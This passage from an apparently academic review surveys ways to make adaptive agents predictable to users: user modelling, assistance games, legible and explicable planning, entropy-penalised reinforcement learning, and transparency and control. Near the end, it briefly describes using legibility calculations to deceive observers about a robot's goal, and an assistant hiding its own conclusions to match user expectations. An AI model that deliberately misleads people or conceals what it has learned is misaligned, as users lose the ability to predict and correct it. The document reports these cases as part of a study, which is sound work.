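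A level 2 model learns a profile of the individual. The Beta counts described earlier are of this type, as are most recommendation systems. The agent takes the correction as evidence that this user prefers Travel, and after enough corrections it can rule out Receipts for her. But the model treats her as passive, with each response simply revealing a preference.

At level 3, the agent models the user as someone who plans but assumes the system she is using is fixed. The agent can then infer her goals from her actions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. If she moves the bill and then opens an itinerary for the same city, she is probably gathering papers for a trip. The agent can rule out goals that would make these steps pointless, such as preparing a tax return, and actions that would serve only those goals. Çelikok and colleagues warn that knowing a person's goal is not enough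 to predict what she will do, because people with the same goal can plan differently. The agent also needs a model of how she plans.

At level 4, the user knows that the agent learns, and she plans accordingly. She may move the bill to teach the agent something, or turn down a suitable suggestion because she expects that accepting it would bring many more like it. A level 2 model would record the refusal as dislike. A level 4 model can rule out that interpretation because it also models what the user expects the agent to do next.

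A small test with ten people compared two versions of an AI system that tried to find a target word. The player chose the word and answered yes or no when the system asked whether other words were relevant to it. One version modelled the answers as coming from a fixed profile of relevance. The other modelled the player as anticipating its next question and answering to steer it. Each person played for 20 target words with both versions. They did better with the version that modelled them as planning, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. Players were told to help the system find the word as fast as possible, which encourages steering, and someone tidying her mail may not have that aim.

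A level 4 model raises the question of how deep the nesting should go, since the user's model of the agent may contain the agent's model of her. Albrecht and Stone review research by Camerer and others which found that people reason to a depth of about one or two steps on average. In experiments with artificial agents, going beyond two levels had no significant benefit.

At higher levels, the agent can rule out more explanations of what the user did, but its choice also depends on more things that she would have to keep track of. Çelikok and colleagues recognise that level 4 has a further weakness, because its statistical model relies on the user being able to understand the system. If she can't predict the agent, she can't steer it, and the agent will interpret her answers as strategic when they are not.

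### Planning around a partner's choices

In Hand and Brain chess, each side has two players. The Brain names a piece and the Hand decides where to move it. If the Brain names the piece she would like to move, the Hand may not see the move she had in mind. She does better to name a piece that the Hand will move well. *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024) uses this game to introduce a mathematical version of the problem.

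In the task, a user and an AI agent look for the highest point of an unknown landscape with three peaks. In each of 20 rounds, the agent picks the first coordinate, x. The user sees x and picks the second coordinate, y. Both then learn the approximate height at that point. The team's score is the greatest height it has found, on a scale up to 100.

The agent's user model describes what the user believes about the landscape, how she changes her beliefs and how she chooses. After each round, her new belief is

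α · (old belief) + (1 − α) · (belief after a full Bayesian update)

If α is 0, she learns everything the measurement implies, and if α is 1, she ignores it. She then picks the y with the highest value of

(expected height) + β · (uncertainty about the height)

with some random error. A larger β makes her more willing to try places she knows little about. The agent starts without knowing α or β and estimates them from her choices. Before each move, it simulates how such a user would respond to each possible x and chooses the one with the best simulated result. An x that passes through the highest peak is a poor choice if the user would respond by picking a valley.

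The researchers tested this strategic agent with four types of simulated user and compared it with a greedy agent, which chose x as if it also controlled y, and a random agent, which chose x at random. Averaged over the four user types, the strategic agent's teams scored about 77, the greedy agent's 69 and the random agent's 64. A single program that controlled both coordinates and had both players' initial information scored 89. The greedy agent did better than the strategic agent in the first few rounds but then tended to settle on a lower peak. The greedy agent also did slightly better overall, by 72 to 70, when neither player began with information about the landscape.

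Individual scores varied by more than 20 points around these averages, and the landscapes were only three variants of one function. The simulated users also followed the same kind of rule that the agent's model assumed, which is the most favourable test for such a model. *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization* reports the largest gains for users who are slow to change their beliefs. However, it labels users with α = 0.1 as slow, when its formula makes them almost perfect learners, so the finding may instead apply to users who change their beliefs quickly.

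Another comparison helps show that an agent gains from planning around a user only to the extent that it can predict her. The full agent judged each x partly by how good the options looked given its own knowledge of the landscape. When the researchers removed that part and left only its prediction of the user's response, scores rose slightly with users who explored little, from about 77 to 79, but fell from about 76 to 71 with users who explored a lot.

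Giving the agent the user's true characteristics made almost no difference to the average score. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had learned the essentials. It could equally mean that an accurate user model does little to improve the score on this task.

Nobody measured whether a user could predict the agent, and tests with simulated users could not have shown this. A person might well find the greedy agent easier to predict, since it always chooses the point it rates best, while the strategic agent's choice also depends on what it expects the user to do with each alternative. The strategic agent also took about a minute to compute each move, which is too long for use with real people.

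### Planning under uncertainty about the user's goal

Assistance games extend this approach to cases in which the agent doesn't know what the user is trying to achieve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game as one in which a human and a robot receive exactly the same reward, but only the human knows the goal g that determines it. Both try to maximise the expected value of

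Σ_t γᵗ · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; g)

R is the reward in round t for the human's and the robot's actions in state s_t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The goal can be anything that defines success. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task in which the goal is a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

This is a case of planning in a partly hidden world. The hidden part is the user's goal, and everything she does is evidence about it. After she takes action a^H, the agent multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

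b′(g) ∝ b(g) · π_H(a^H | s, g)

The term π_H is the user's policy, so the agent needs a model of how she acts as well as a list of what she might want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that how a single observed action changes the agent's belief depends on that entire policy.

How much the mail assistant learns from an action depends on how reliably that action reflects the user's preference. Its user either sorts hotel bills by trip, under Travel, or collects them for expense claims, under Receipts, and the assistant considers both equally likely. She then drags a bill to Travel. If she files carelessly, she might do this 60 per cent of the time when she sorts by trip and 40 per cent when she doesn't. The probability that she sorts by trip becomes 0.6, and with the values from the deletion example, the assistant would ask before filing the next bill. If she is deliberately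 teaching the assistant, the figures might be 95 and 5 per cent, so the same drag raises the probability to 0.95 and the assistant files the next bill under Travel without asking.

With a fixed model of the user's behaviour, the agent can look for its best response, which is the policy that earns the most reward on average with a user who behaves that way. Finding it can take a lot of computation. Early methods for solving the whole game had to consider, at every step, each possible rule that assigns a user action to every goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or almost ten million. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Their method also doesn't require her to be perfectly rational.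 In the solutions they computed, the human chose actions that taught the robot her goal, and the robot interpreted them as lessons. Even so, *AssistanceZero* notes that the earlier studies it reviews had about ten possible goals or fewer and took place in small grid worlds.

An agent that is uncertain about the goal may choose an action that isn't the best one for any of the goals it considers. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) infers what a person probably wants from her actions and instructions, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the mail assistant gives a probability of 0.6 to sorting by trip and 0.4 to sorting for claims. The cost is 10 for putting a bill in the wrong folder, 0 for the right folder, and 2 for leaving it in the inbox with a flag. Filing the bill under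 Travel then has an expected cost of 4, filing it under Receipts 6, and flagging it 2, so the assistant flags it. A user with either goal would have filed the bill, so she will find the flag odd unless she realises that the assistant is unsure of her goal.

### Wrong models, changing models and unknown rules

An agent that tries to do what its user wants should be easy for her to predict when its model of her is right, it is confident and one action is clearly best, because she knows what she wants. In most other cases, knowing what she wants is less help in predicting what the agent will do.

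An agent with a wrong model can still be easy to predict. Suppose a designer has fixed the probability that people want shop newsletters deleted at 0.9, and the assistant never revises it. A user who enjoys these newsletters loses all of them, but after a week she knows which messages the assistant will delete and can have them sent to another address. The mistakes are regular because the model is wrong in the same way every time, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learn regular errors more easily than erratic ones.

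If the assistant keeps updating its model, it may stop making the mistake, but she has to find out when. When its estimate is near 0.69, one response can make it switch from asking about a whole class of newsletters to deleting them. The thresholds can also move if the assistant learns how its user values each outcome. For example, if she complains about being asked too often, the assistant might lower the value of an unwanted question from −0.1 to −0.4. Asking is then worth p − 0.4, so the assistant asks only between probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, instead of between 0.14 and 0.69. Most of the questions that disappear are about newsletters it now leaves alone. But it also deletes those between 0.6 and 0.69 without asking, which she didn't intend when she complained.

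LookOut had several features that could help users cope with this, though Horvitz does not report testing their effect on predictability. Users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves. They could also schedule retraining, so that the user model changed at times they chose.

To know the rule, the user needs to know the thresholds and have some idea of the probability the agent will assign to a particular message. A setting in LookOut's manual mode could help her learn this safely. In that mode, the program acted only when she clicked its icon, but she could have it display a red check mark whenever it would have acted by itself. Holding the cursor over the icon showed a summary of what it would have done. She could compare her expectations with the program's choices for as long as she liked before letting it act unasked. She would not need this practice with a hard limit, which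 can be explained in one sentence.

### Checking whether a model still fits

An agent that relies on a user model needs some way to notice when the model is wrong. Comparing it with other models is not enough because, as Albrecht and Stone point out, Bayesian updating ranks the available models but can't show that any of them is correct.

An assistant might consider only two models of its user, one in which she accepts 90 per cent of its suggestions and one in which she accepts 80 per cent. She then accepts 10 out of 20. If both models were equally likely at the start, the 80 per cent model now has a probability of about 99.7 per cent, because the result is about 315 times more likely under that model. It is still a poor model of a user who accepts half of the suggestions. A statistical test can reveal this by measuring how surprising the data would be if the model were true. A user who really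 accepted 80 per cent of suggestions would accept 10 or fewer out of 20 only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

This simple test works because the model predicts the same acceptance rate every time, but most user models predict something different for each message. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) developed a test for that case in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* Their algorithm generates a sequence of actions from the model's predictions, to compare with the actions that the modelled person or program really takes. It scores both sequences on how well they agree with the model and calculates the difference. To estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce, it generates more sequences from the model, typically 50. It rejects the model if the observed difference would be very rare by chance, with a p-value below 0.01.

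The researchers ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. The model was correct in half of them. The simulated behaviour was random and did not respond to the other side's actions. With suitable scores, the test was often close to 100 per cent accurate, even with 20 possible actions, and each update took at most about ten milliseconds. A score based only on how often each action occurred was very bad at detecting wrong models, because over a long run all the random behaviours produced every action about equally often.

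The test was much less reliable at rejecting wrong models of adaptive behaviour, in which each side's actions depended on the other's. This was because parts of the behaviour never came up. An assistant that deletes every shop newsletter unasked may never learn what its user would have done with one, so its model of her could be wrong on that point and still pass every test. When the researchers made the other side act randomly, more of the behaviour appeared and accuracy improved substantially. But a mail assistant that acted randomly to test its user model would surprise its user. Albrecht and Stone add that such probing may change the behaviour the agent is trying to learn about, and they list how to do it safely as an open problem.

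After rejecting a model, an agent can build a new one or fall back on a cautious default, such as asking about everything. It can also allow for error before any test fails. One method that Albrecht and Stone review considers every model within a distance δ of the learned one and chooses the action whose worst result across those models is best. In the newsletter example, setting δ to 0.1 raises both thresholds by 0.1, so the assistant starts to ask at about 0.24 and to delete at about 0.79. At an estimate of 0.75, the assistant would ask instead of deleting as it did before. The method comes from research on games against opponents who exploit any weakness, so it may be more cautious than a cooperative user requires. If the assistant increases δ only when its model stops fitting, the user will see it start asking about newsletters it has deleted for months, even though the newsletters have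 not changed.

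## Choosing actions the user will expect

An agent that models its user's goals tries to do what she wants, and any predictability is a side effect. A designer can instead have the agent optimise for the user's expectations as well, so that it gives up some performance to choose actions she will find less surprising. The agent must then estimate her mental model as well as her goals. Much of this work comes from robotics, because a person working beside a moving robot arm has to guess where it will go next.

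### Matching an expectation or revealing a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the motion.

The two can conflict in the mail assistant as well. Suppose its user is watching as it starts to sort 40 messages, either by trip or by expense claim. She probably expects it to start with the oldest message. But if the oldest ten are boarding passes, which belong under Travel in both schemes, watching it file them won't show her which scheme it is following. Starting with a hotel bill would show her at once, though she might wonder why it had skipped the boarding passes.

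Both measures depend on a cost C that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a path ξ is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path scores highest. For legibility, the observer compares the possible goals by how much progress the robot has made towards each. If its hand has moved from the start S to a point Q, the probability of goal G is

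P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

P(G) is the probability of the goal before the hand moved, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching it from a given point. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining, which makes early clarity count for more.

Suppose two bottles stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right, and the robot must pick up the right one. If the cost function is path length in units of 10 centimetres, the straight path has a cost of 4.12. Halfway along it, the hand is 2.06 units from the right bottle and 2.5 from the left one, so an observer who started with no preference gives the right bottle a probability of 61 per cent. If the hand instead swings out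 to a point 10 centimetres to the right of that halfway point, it is still 2.06 units from the right bottle but 3.20 from the left one, and the probability rises to 76 per cent. The detour lengthens the path to 4.56 units, which makes it 35 per cent less predictable than the straight path.

### What people expected of a reaching arm

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a fuller account of the theory and its tests. In an online study, 432 people watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. The reach followed either a more predictable path or a more legible one. Some participants imagined the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

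People identified the goal better from the legible paths, scoring an average of 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. Both effects were small, each explaining only about 2 per cent of the variation.

The predictable path clearly matched expectations better than the legible one for the dot, but not for HERB, whose legible path matched them at least as well. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the predictable path also did better for the human, but they print a p-value of 0.28, which would not support this unless it is a misprint.

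To find out what had gone wrong with HERB, the researchers asked five more people what path they expected and why. Each person expected a different path. One thought the robot's large hand would have to come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The predictability formula requires a cost function that matches the observer's expectations, so each of these five people would have needed a different one.

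The legibility formula has a different weakness. With the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used, the score always rises as the path swings further from the wrong object, so a planner without a limit could make the path arbitrarily strange. They therefore capped the cost and tested seven caps with the dot, using responses from 297 people. Legibility improved as the cap rose to 40, but no further. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. They were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with the straight path or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. The formula cannot represent that belief, because it divides all the probability among the goals it lists.

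### Plans that reveal their own endings

A user who knows an agent's goal may still not know how the agent will pursue it. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the rest. They measure this by the probability that the observer infers the remaining actions correctly:

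P_t = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t)

Their model assumes that people expect cheaper ways of finishing more strongly than expensive ones, so that

P_t = exp(−β · c(remainder)) / Σ_r exp(−β · c(r))

The sum covers every possible way r of finishing, and β sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient.

Suppose first step A leaves two ways to finish, with costs of 10 and 10.2, and first step B leaves two with costs of 11 and 14. If β is 1, the observer gives the lower-cost finish a probability of 55 per cent after A and 95 per cent after B. A planner that maximises P₁ chooses B, even though the rest of the plan then costs more. The cost of the first step cancels out of the formula, so the planner would choose B even if that step were a long detour. With t = 0, the observer sees no steps in advance, and the most predictable plan is the one with the lowest cost.

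*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a simpler score that is inversely proportional to the number of ways to complete the plan in the human's mental model. It would rate the two first steps equally because each leaves two ways to finish, even though the observer is nearly certain after one step and close to guessing after the other.

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on tasks in which a robot has to visit several targets in any order. In one layout with five targets, the shortest route starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three is unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

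In an online experiment, 200 people saw a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. The shortest route was easiest to predict for people who had seen no visits, and the 1-predictable route was easiest for those who had seen one. After two visits, both specially planned routes were easier to predict than the shortest, with no significant difference between them. The model's predicted success rates correlated closely with people's actual rates (r = 0.87). However, the researchers chose layouts where they expected their method to help most, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary layouts.

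People did not always like a plan just because they could predict how it would end. The 2-predictable robot often began with two moves that seemed senseless, and some participants found it misleading even when they could predict the rest. One participant who had seen fewer than two targets wanted to "beat this robot against a wall". The 1-predictable robot was generally more popular among people who had seen at least one target. Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising for several values of t at once, so that no part of the plan is too strange.

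They also tested whether people could use their predictions. Fourteen participants steered a small robot that had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before a larger autonomous robot did. They succeeded more often when the larger robot used the 1-predictable planner than when it took the shortest route, and 12 preferred working with that planner.

An agent can give this kind of help only if it keeps to a plan. Rabanser and colleagues tested language-model agents and found that the order of their actions varied more than the types of action. A user who had watched one of these agents start a task would therefore have had a better idea of which tools it would use than when it would use them.

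### Doing what the user expects or explaining why not

People often expect the wrong plan because they lack some information. For example, a person directing a rescue robot from outside a damaged building may have only a map from before the accident. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) uses this example to compare two ways for the robot to respond.

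The first is explicable planning. The robot has its own model of the environment and an estimate of the person's mental model. An explicable plan must be possible in the environment model and close to optimal in the mental model. Explicability is a weaker requirement than predictability. If the person would find any of three routes sensible, the robot can take any of them without surprising her, but she can't predict which one it will take.

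The second way is to choose the plan that actually takes the least work and explain the facts that make it so. In the rescue example, rubble blocks the route the person expects. The robot can clear another blocked passage and take a route similar to the expected one, and then it has to explain only that the original route is blocked. Or it can go through gaps where walls have collapsed, which takes less work but requires it to explain three changes to the map.

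Chakraborti and colleagues combine the two in a planner called MEGA, which chooses a plan π and an explanation E to minimise

|E| + α · (C(π) − C*)

Here |E| is the number of facts the robot explains, C(π) is the plan's real cost and C* is the lowest possible real cost. The explanation must make the plan the lowest-cost one in the person's updated mental model. As α increases, the robot's preference shifts from plans that need little explanation to efficient ones.

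In the maps they used to test the planner on people, the three kinds of plan had these average values. The last row follows from the formula:

| | Cheapest plan, explained | Balanced plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to explain | 2.5 | 1 | None |
| Real cost | 5.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Value to minimise | 2.5 | 1 + 3α | 10.5α |

On these averages, the explicable plan is best if α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan is best from there to 0.5, and the lowest-cost plan is best above 0.5. Avoiding explanations altogether nearly triples the cost of the plan.

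The 27 participants took the role of the person outside the building and judged, for each of 12 maps, whether the robot's plan was the best possible. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 for an explanation. They asked for explanations significantly less often when the plan was explicable. Balanced plans needed shorter explanations than optimal plans, but participants asked about both roughly as often, because neither looked best on the old map.

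Even with explicable plans, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged caution, since asking for an explanation carried little penalty and participants were told they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people can't always work out the best route, even on a map they know. A plan can therefore be the best one according to a person's mental model without her realising it. The participants also judged plans they had already seen, so the results show how surprising the plans were, not whether anyone could have predicted them.

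MEGA assumes that the robot knows the person's mental model. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) instead describes a planner that learns to predict how people will judge a plan, and selects plans by their predicted explicability or predictability. MEGA is also slow, because it searches through possible changes to the mental model. On six standard planning problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the two models differed in two respects, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

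Chakraborti and colleagues suggest using MEGA after a software update. A robot that has just gained new abilities could explain a few of them and otherwise keep to its old behaviour, so that its user can catch up gradually. The compatibility penalty described earlier also protects what users have learned, but by limiting what the new version learns. With MEGA, the robot has the new abilities from the start and chooses when to use them.

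### Penalising uncertainty during training

Reinforcement learning normally gives an agent no reason to be predictable, because only the reward counts. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add a penalty for behaviour that is hard to forecast. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL, looks for a policy π that maximises

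E[Σ_t γᵗ R_t] − k · h(π)

The first term is the usual expected reward, in which γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The second is the entropy rate h multiplied by a weight k. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per step about the agent's next state, given its past states.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If an agent has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step, each step is as hard to predict as a coin toss, so over ten steps the agent has the equivalent of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely paths. At 0.1 bits per step, it has the equivalent of two.

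Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 with an entropy rate of 1 bit, and another earns 9.5 with 0.1 bits. Their scores are 10 − k and 9.5 − 0.1k, so the second scores higher when k is above about 0.56. A value of k is meaningful only relative to the reward scale. If a designer doubled all the rewards, this threshold would rise to about 1.11.

To train an agent on this objective, Jarne Ornia and colleagues turn the entropy rate into a cost for each step. In state x, the local entropy is

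l(x) = −Σ_y P_π(x, y) log P_π(x, y)

where P_π(x, y) is the probability that the agent moves from x to y under its policy. If the next state depends only on the current one, the uncertainty of a long path is the sum of the uncertainties of its steps, apart from the uncertainty about where it starts. Dividing by the number of steps makes the starting term vanish, so the entropy rate is the long-run average of l:

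h(π) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) Σ_t E[l(x_t)]

Reinforcement learning has standard methods for minimising an average cost, but they need a cost that is fixed for each state and action. The local entropy changes whenever the policy does. The researchers therefore replace it with a surrogate that measures only how uncertain the result of a particular action u is:

s(x, u) = −Σ_y P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y)

The surrogate leaves out uncertainty about which action the agent will choose. Suppose the mail assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to file a bill under Receipts or Travel. The result of each action is certain, so the surrogate is 0 for both. But the bill is equally likely to end up in either folder, so the local entropy is 1 bit. In general, the average surrogate can't exceed the local entropy, because choosing randomly among actions can add uncertainty about the next state but never remove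 any. The two are equal if the policy is deterministic.

This is enough to show that minimising the surrogate can also minimise the real entropy rate. Write h_s for the long-run average of the surrogate. A standard result guarantees that some deterministic policy d has the lowest h_s of all policies. For any other policy π,

h(d) = h_s(d) ≤ h_s(π) ≤ h(π)

The equality holds because d is deterministic. The first inequality holds because d minimises the surrogate, and the second because the surrogate never exceeds the real entropy. Therefore, no policy has a lower entropy rate than d.

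A random policy can also minimise the surrogate without minimising the real entropy rate. If every action has only one possible result, h_s is 0 for every policy, so the penalty doesn't discourage an assistant from choosing its actions at random. Ignoring this randomness helps during training because it leaves the agent free to explore. Once training ends, a developer can remove the randomness by having the agent always take the policy's average or most probable action.

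In practice, the agent doesn't know how likely each result is, so it has to learn an environment model. After each stretch of experience, the program trains this model to predict the next state and estimates the surrogate from the size of the model's prediction errors. It then adjusts the policy towards higher reward and lower entropy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that training several interdependent models is difficult.

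### Slower on the highway, faster on the roundabout

Over ten runs, a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with the penalty moved much more regularly than the same robots trained with ordinary PPO, keeping to a far smaller range of heights and angles.

The driving tests show more clearly what the agents gave up. On a simulated highway, agents earned reward for driving at a desired speed and lost it for collisions. These are the average results for DQN, PPO and a version of PPO with the entropy penalty:

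| | Total reward | Length of run | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17.51 | 20.92 | 6.51 | −0.37 |
| PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Penalty, k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Penalty, k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Penalty, k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

The entropy rates can be negative because position and speed are continuous and the researchers estimated entropy from the logarithm of the squared prediction error. If they used natural logarithms, the fall from −0.88 to −1.51 means the typical squared error almost halved.

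The agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their runs lasted longer, presumably because they crashed less often, so they earned more total reward. Their total reward also varied less from run to run. Their reward per step was lower, at 0.71 with k = 0.5 compared with 0.77 for PPO. Most of the change came with the smallest penalty, and raising k from 0.5 to 1 made almost no difference.

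On a roundabout, the same penalty led agents to drive at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty and getting through it quickly reduced their entropy. The researchers reasonably describe slow driving without overtaking as more predictable, but a person waiting to enter a roundabout might not expect a car to speed through it. The penalty rewards whatever makes the next state easier to forecast and doesn't account for what people expect.

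### Where low entropy and expected behaviour fall short

In these tests, the agent's own environment model makes the forecasts, and it learns from the agent's states and actions. A user has much less information, which is why she could only guess what the deterministic, character-counting mail assistant would do. An entropy measure that is useful to her would have to be based on what she can see and remember, and her uncertainty would be harder to estimate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that even the ordinary entropy rate becomes much harder to estimate when the agent can observe only part of its environment.

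Penalising uncertain outcomes can also discourage an assistant from asking questions. If the user is equally likely to answer "Receipts" or "Travel", asking leads to an uncertain next state and adds a penalty of one bit, while filing the bill without asking leads to a certain state. But the user may have expected the question, and she knows what she will answer. A designer could avoid this penalty by leaving her replies out of the entropy calculation.

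Like the consistency scores, the entropy rate describes a fixed policy, so it doesn't capture changes that come from learning. Lowering it also doesn't make separately trained agents behave alike, which the QED method of Hussing and colleagues does, so the two methods could complement each other.

Methods that rely on people's expectations must account for changes in those expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa propose learning the cost function from people's demonstrations of how they think the robot should move, and also letting people get used to the robot. Their early results suggest that familiarity helps when the robot's movements follow a natural cost function, but much less when they don't. Designers therefore can't choose just any cost function and rely on users to learn it.

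If the agent's estimate of the user's mental model is outdated, the agent may try to meet an expectation she no longer has. Suppose she has worked out that the assistant now recognises trips, but it still estimates that she expects filing by sender. It will then choose a worse folder to match that expectation, and the choice will surprise her.

Meeting a user's expectation can take a lot of unnecessary work, even if the agent has estimated that expectation correctly. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, an update lets a Mars rover carry several samples at once. An observer who knows only an older, more cautious version expects the rover to collect and report soil and rock samples before it takes a photograph. The updated rover needs only to take the photograph, but it would have to carry out five extra actions first to meet this expectation. The observer would see nothing to correct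 her view, so she would expect the same five actions next time.

Doing what the user expects can also hide what an agent has learned. An assistant may have concluded that hotel bills belong under Travel but keep filing them under Receipts because its user expects it to. The user doesn't see this conclusion, so she can't say whether it is right. If a later update gives less weight to her expectations, all her hotel bills may suddenly start going to Travel, even though the assistant reached its conclusion months earlier.

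An agent that can work out which movements make its goal clear can also work out which ones suggest a different goal, so it could use the same calculations to mislead people deliberately. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the legibility formulas to deception, gestures and assisted remote control. As a robot moves deceptively, an observer who sees only the motion may become more confident about the wrong goal.

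## Letting users inspect and correct the agent

An assistant that has concluded that hotel bills belong under Travel could show its user this conclusion and let her correct it. Transparency is the extent to which an agent shows the user what it believes, why it acted and how it will change. Explicable planning changes the agent's actions to fit the user's mental model, whereas transparency improves the mental model without changing the actions. If the user can also make corrections, she can change what the agent will do as well as predict it.

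### What an agent can show

Displaying the user model helps when it differs from what the user thinks the assistant has learned about her. If the mail assistant's settings page lists "sorts hotel bills by trip", she can tell where the next bill will go. She may also notice that the assistant has mistaken a one-off expense claim for a habit. But the list doesn't show how the assistant uses each entry, so she may not foresee that the hotel-bill entry will also lead it to file restaurant receipts under Travel.

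Giving the reason for an action helps a user who has inferred the wrong rule. A user who thinks the assistant sorts by sender may be surprised to find her bank's message in Travel. The explanation "subject contains 'itinerary'" corrects her rule and should help her predict where other messages will go. But it covers only one message, and the next one may contain words that outweigh "itinerary".

If the assistant shows how certain it is, the user can better predict which of its actions will be wrong. She can also see why it files one bill but asks about the next. This works only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and most of the language-model agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were poor at distinguishing the two.

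An expectation can also be right when she forms it and wrong a week later. If the assistant notifies her of what it has just learned, such as "bills from this hotel now go to Travel", she knows which expectation to revise. Otherwise she has to discover the change when a bill is misplaced. An assistant that learns from every message can't announce every small change in its estimates, but it could announce those that change what it does, such as when an estimate crosses the threshold for filing without asking.

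### What a user can control

Control over single actions mainly reduces the harm from a wrong prediction. An approval request shows the user what the assistant is about to do while she can still stop it. An undo button works only after the action, so it is adequate for moving a message but not for sending one.

A user can deal with the cause of a repeated surprise by editing the user model, either deleting a wrong entry or adding a rule of her own. I-EMS, the mail sorter described earlier, can combine rules that the user writes with rules that it learns. Jameson reports a simulation with 5,100 messages that one person had sorted over three months. When the two kinds of rule disagreed, the person's own rule took precedence. The combination left fewer messages without a suggested folder than either kind of rule alone, and was as accurate as the person's rules. Because her own rules take precedence,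 a user can predict what will happen to any message they cover, however much the program learns about the rest.

If the user switches learning off, what she already knows about the assistant stays true, but the assistant stops improving. An assistant that stores notes needs two switches, one to stop it from adding notes and one to stop it from using those it has. If she only stops it from adding notes, the old ones will still affect where her mail goes.

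### Jameson's threats and remedies

These measures are part of a wider scheme in which Jameson links typical properties of user-adaptive systems to five threats to usability. Users may find a system hard to predict and understand, and they may lose control over it. A system can also be obtrusive, demanding attention the user needs for her main task, and it can infringe her privacy. Finally, it can narrow her experience, because she learns less about a subject if a system does the searching for her.

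Preventive measures keep a property from causing trouble in the first place. Jameson lists six, shown here with hypothetical examples for a mail assistant:

| Typical property | Preventive measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex processing | Use simple modelling techniques | Sort by a few readable rules |
| Humanlike appearance | Craft the system's image carefully | Show a folder icon instead of a talking face |
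| Incomplete data about the user | Acquire a lot of data about her | Study a year of filed mail before acting |
| Adaptation that she can observe | Make it less observable | Keep the folder list in a fixed order |
| Data collection without her input | Inform her about it | List the actions the assistant learns from |
| Taking over her work | Leave her opportunities to explore | Let her browse the unsorted mail |

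Remedies deal with a threat that has already arisen. Besides offering inspection, explanation and approval, the system can let the user set parameters and control what data it collects. It can also time its messages to suit what she is doing, limit other people's access to her data, deliberately vary what it offers, and take over control gradually.

Many of these measures conflict. Approval requests give the user control but interrupt her. Deliberately varying the suggestions broadens what she sees but makes the next one harder to predict. Hiding the agent's adaptation avoids distracting her but gives her less to learn from.

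If the assistant takes over gradually, the user has time to learn how it handles one kind of message before it starts filing that kind without asking. It might take over newsletters after 20 correct suggestions in a row, and hotel bills only later. Even a run of 20 is weaker evidence than it seems, because an assistant that is right only 86 per cent of the time would achieve it about once in 20 attempts. The user would therefore want an easy way to take back control.

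### Scrutable user models

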